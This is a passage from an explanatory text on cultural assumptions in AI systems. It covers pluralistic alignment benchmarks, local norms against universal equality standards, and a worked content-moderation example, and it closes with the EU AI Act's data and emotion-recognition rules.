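| Let users set the norm | Offer blunt and indirect drafts of an email | Testing every setting | Most users keep the default, or some choose a norm that harms others |
| Narrow the permitted use | Screen for dementia only in groups on which the tool works well | Other people wait longer or get nothing | Customers ignore the limit |
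| Disclose the assumption | State that "polite" means polite to staff in one office | Very little | People do not read the notice, or cannot act on it |
| Do not build | Abandon a classifier that looks for criminals' faces | Any benefit the system would have had | The old process continues, with its own faults |

The right remedy depends partly on where the assumption entered. If the model was trained to predict the wrong target, relabelling the data will not fix the problem. Changing the target will do little good if the same annotators apply the same cultural norms when they label the data for it. Disclosure is enough for a harmless assumption and should accompany a defensible one. It is not enough for an assumption that must be removed, because people who are told about the harm still can't avoid it.

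Refusing to build a system also has consequences for the people it would have served. Amsterdam, for example, went back to biased caseworkers when it stopped its welfare model. Refusing can still be the right decision, but developers should compare the system with the process that will continue without it, not with a faultless one.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Researchers study several of these remedies for language models as pluralistic alignment, which means designing a system to serve people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms. Suppose someone asks whether to serve alcohol at a family gathering.

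- An **Overton pluralistic** model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, including reasons to serve it and reasons not to. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- A **steerably pluralistic** model answers faithfully from a view that someone specifies, such as that of an observant Muslim host.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60 percent of that population would serve alcohol, the model recommends it 60 percent of the time.

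*Showing the range of answers.* Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested eight models with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on one another's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented them. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its group rated the answer at least 4 on average. A model's score is the average share of viewpoints it covered.

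The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint. Covering one viewpoint per question would have scored about 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would have raised the score to only 0.69. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The score gives rare and common views equal weight. On gun control, participants held six views. An answer that represented only support for stricter laws (61 percent of participants) and one mixed position (5 percent) would score 0.33, or 2 out of 6. If each view were weighted by its share of participants, the same answer would score about 0.66. Developers have to choose a scoring method based on whether they care more about representing most people or including every view.

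Covering more views also has drawbacks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's view can lower another group's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance if developers misjudge which answers are reasonable. Models may also cover fewer views when a wider range would be most useful. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), Mundada, Surana and colleagues found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own belief.

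*Steering.* A model that changes its answers when someone names a group has not necessarily moved closer to that group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest measuring

improvement = distance(default answers, group's answers) − distance(steered answers, group's answers).

Steering can move a model in the right direction but too far. If 70 percent of a group would say yes to a question, and steering raises the model's rate of answering yes from 50 percent to 95 percent, the gap between the model and the group grows from 20 points to 25, an improvement of −5 points. Such overshoot is one way that steering produces stereotypes.

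Later training can also make steering harder. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models were poor at picking up a pattern of answers from examples, while models trained with a different method usually did about as well as pretrained ones. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's decision process could reach similar accuracy. A test of outputs alone would not show which organisation's values a model was applying.

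Developers often try to make a model match a population by training it further on that population's survey answers. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on six small models with World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Every model's answers moved 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100 closer to those of the people it was imitating. But the average difference between the answers a model gave for different countries fell below 11 points in all six, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. In one model, this difference fell from 17.5 to 0.5 while the match improved by about 2 points.

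A model can match individual people more often by giving less varied answers. If 60 percent of people choose A and 40 percent choose B, a model that always answers A matches a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. A model that answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time reproduces the population's distribution exactly but matches a random person only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Scoring the two models by individual accuracy therefore favors the first, even though it never gives the minority's answer.

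A model can also match a population as a whole and be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that 50 percent of the population chooses A.

Of the three forms, steering seems the most useful for everyday requests, if the user chooses the view. Showing a range suits open questions of value, where the user has time to read and nobody needs an immediate decision. Matching a population suits simulated surveys, if the simulation is accurate enough, but makes little sense for individual decisions. For example, a benefits office that matched a divided public might approve 60 percent of identical claims and reject the rest, which would be an absurd way to treat claimants.

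### Local norms and fixed standards

None of these methods determines which views a system should accept. One side of the main dispute holds that a system should follow the norms of the place where people use it, because those people live with the results and understand their customs better than a developer abroad, who has no mandate to reform them. Outsiders have also often presented their own habits as universal standards. OpenAI gives a related reason for not training models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society. Doing so, it writes, would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

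The other side holds that some standards, such as equal treatment of women and minorities, should apply everywhere. If employers in a country habitually rate women lower, an interview tool trained on their ratings will follow the local norm and reject capable women. Those women are local too, and they probably had less influence over the norm than the employers did. Equality is also more than a foreign demand, since nearly every state has ratified the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, although many did so with reservations.

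Defenders of local norms can reply that people interpret "equal treatment" differently. When GPT-5.6 Terra labelled advice about the hijab sexist, it applied an interpretation that the Arabic-speaking annotators often rejected. Some women give such advice themselves, and a platform that deleted it to promote equality would silence them. Opponents of this view can answer that rejecting an applicant because she is a woman is clearly unequal treatment, even if advice about the hijab is a harder case.

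Much of the disagreement is about whether people may apply a norm to others who reject it. A model has little reason to object when an Iranian wants help declining an offer politely, because the user is applying a custom to their own life, whereas an employer who marks women down is applying a norm to people who cannot refuse it. Developers could therefore have models follow local norms in manners and in advice about a user's own life, but keep fixed standards for decisions about other people. This division is not culturally neutral, because it assumes that individuals are the ones entitled to choose. Someone who thinks that families or religious communities should decide these matters could reasonably call that another imported assumption. Still, the division protects people who dissent from a local norm without preventing anyone else from living by it.

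OpenAI draws a similar line in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that uses the local curriculum. No local version may help with persecution or mass surveillance. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires the company to leave something out, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. These rules are clearer for facts than for values. For example, an accurate description of a country's marriage law leaves open whether the model should call the law unjust.

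### Who speaks for a culture

A developer who decides to follow local norms still has to find out what they are, and the easiest organisation to ask is often a government. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A brother of the country's president chairs G42, the AI company involved. One person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

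A government can state what its law requires, but it is not necessarily a reliable source on what people believe. Most residents of the Emirates are foreign nationals, so even an honest account of Emirati customs would leave out most of the population. OpenAI's promises about facts and disclosure cover its own consumer products, and it is unclear whether they would apply to a version built for a government. Disclosure is also only a partial remedy. Albergotti writes that if a country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user who asked about gay rights might learn only that the request broke the law.

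Surveys and community workshops reach more people than a ministry does, but someone still has to decide whom to include. Developers can at least record who supplied a norm, who disagreed with it, and who would be worse off under it.

Inferring the norm from a user's nationality creates a different problem. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four models answer surveys as people from several countries, and measured how far each country's answers were from the average across countries. When the prompt gave only a country, the models exaggerated these differences to between 184 and 501 percent of those among real people. When the prompt gave a detailed personal profile, the differences shrank to between 14 and 59 percent. The profiles for every country drew on the same list of details, which may explain part of the shrinkage. Detailed profiles also usually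 gave the closest match to each country's real answers, so a developer who checked only that match would have chosen the method that most reduced the differences between countries.

For most tasks, it is simpler to ask users what they need than to infer it from their background. A Korean engineer in Berlin may want a blunt email to a landlord and a deferential one to an uncle in Busan. The model cannot determine which to write from the engineer's nationality or location, but it can ask a short question about the recipient. Many users will skip the question, so developers still need a default, but they can base it on the task and make it easy to change.

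### When one message in ten divides two communities

In the earlier example of the moderation model, 20 of the 200 messages had the majority label "inoffensive" only because the three annotators from the first community outvoted the two from the second.

If the model leaves the 20 messages up, the error harms members of the second community. They can report an insult only after they have read it, and their complaints will fail if moderators use the same majority labels. They are also unlikely to accept the makeup of a hiring list as the reason for the rule. Developers therefore have to drop the assumption that the majority label is right for everyone. Deleting all 20 messages would shift the harm to writers and readers in the first community, who would have an equally good complaint.

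Several remedies fail here. Relabelling with equal numbers of labellers from each community produces a tie. Local versions don't help if the two communities live in the same city and read the same discussions. The platform also can't offer two answers, because a message either stays up or comes down, though it can hide a message behind a warning.

Letting readers set the norm is more promising. Suppose 1,000 readers from the first community and 500 from the second would each see all 20 messages. Leaving the messages up causes 10,000 unwanted views, and deleting them removes 20,000 views that readers did not object to. An optional filter could prevent many of the unwanted views while keeping many of the others. If 70 percent of the second community turned it on and it caught 80 percent of the disputed messages, it would prevent 5,600 unwanted views and leave 4,400. But if only 10 percent turned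 it on, 9,200 would remain. The 80 percent catch rate may also be optimistic, because researchers have struggled to predict which comments people will dispute.

The platform also has to read the messages. Suppose 16 are coarse jokes and four urge employers not to hire members of the second community. A filter is a reasonable remedy for the jokes, but it doesn't prevent the harm from the other four, which comes from employers reading them, even if the people they target never do. For those four, the platform needs one rule for everyone, and the first community's lack of offence is a weak reason to leave them up.

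The developers could therefore change the target by asking annotators whether a message would insult some readers, and separately whether it urges people to treat a group worse, instead of whether it is "offensive". The first answer would control the optional filter, and a yes to the second would lead to removal. The platform could also narrow the model's use, so that a disputed joke never counts towards suspending an account, and publish the rule with examples. These changes require new labels, two sets of tests and people to hear appeals. Annotators will still disagree about some messages, such as a joke about never hiring a cousin from the other side of town.

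### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Developers must examine the data for possible biases and state their assumptions about what the data measure. A company that trained an interview tool only on data from Chicago would therefore need to explain why the data suited applicants in Lisbon.

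These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The amendment also makes some bias checks easier. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and religion, which developers may need to compare error rates. A new *Article 4a* allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The article extends this permission to other AI systems, which could include the moderation model, but the extension does not require developers to carry out the checks.

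The Act's limits on emotion recognition directly address a cultural assumption. Its preamble expresses concern about the science behind such systems, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for instance, may not use software to judge from its workers' voices whether they are angry. Elsewhere, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and organisations that use it must tell the people exposed to it. Cobalt notes that the rules in Article 50, which include this disclosure duty, have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a tool that rated only typed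 messages for politeness would probably fall outside it.

The law leaves much of the decision to developers. It sets no number for "sufficiently representative" and does not list the communities that make up a setting. When two communities disagree about labels, someone has to decide whose judgement counts before anyone can say whether the labels are "free of errors". If local employers marked women down, data from those employers would closely match the setting, and developers would have to rely on the duty to check for bias and on equality law to reject the data. Neither that duty nor equality law is likely to settle whether a candidate who begins an interview by talking about her home town has answered the question.
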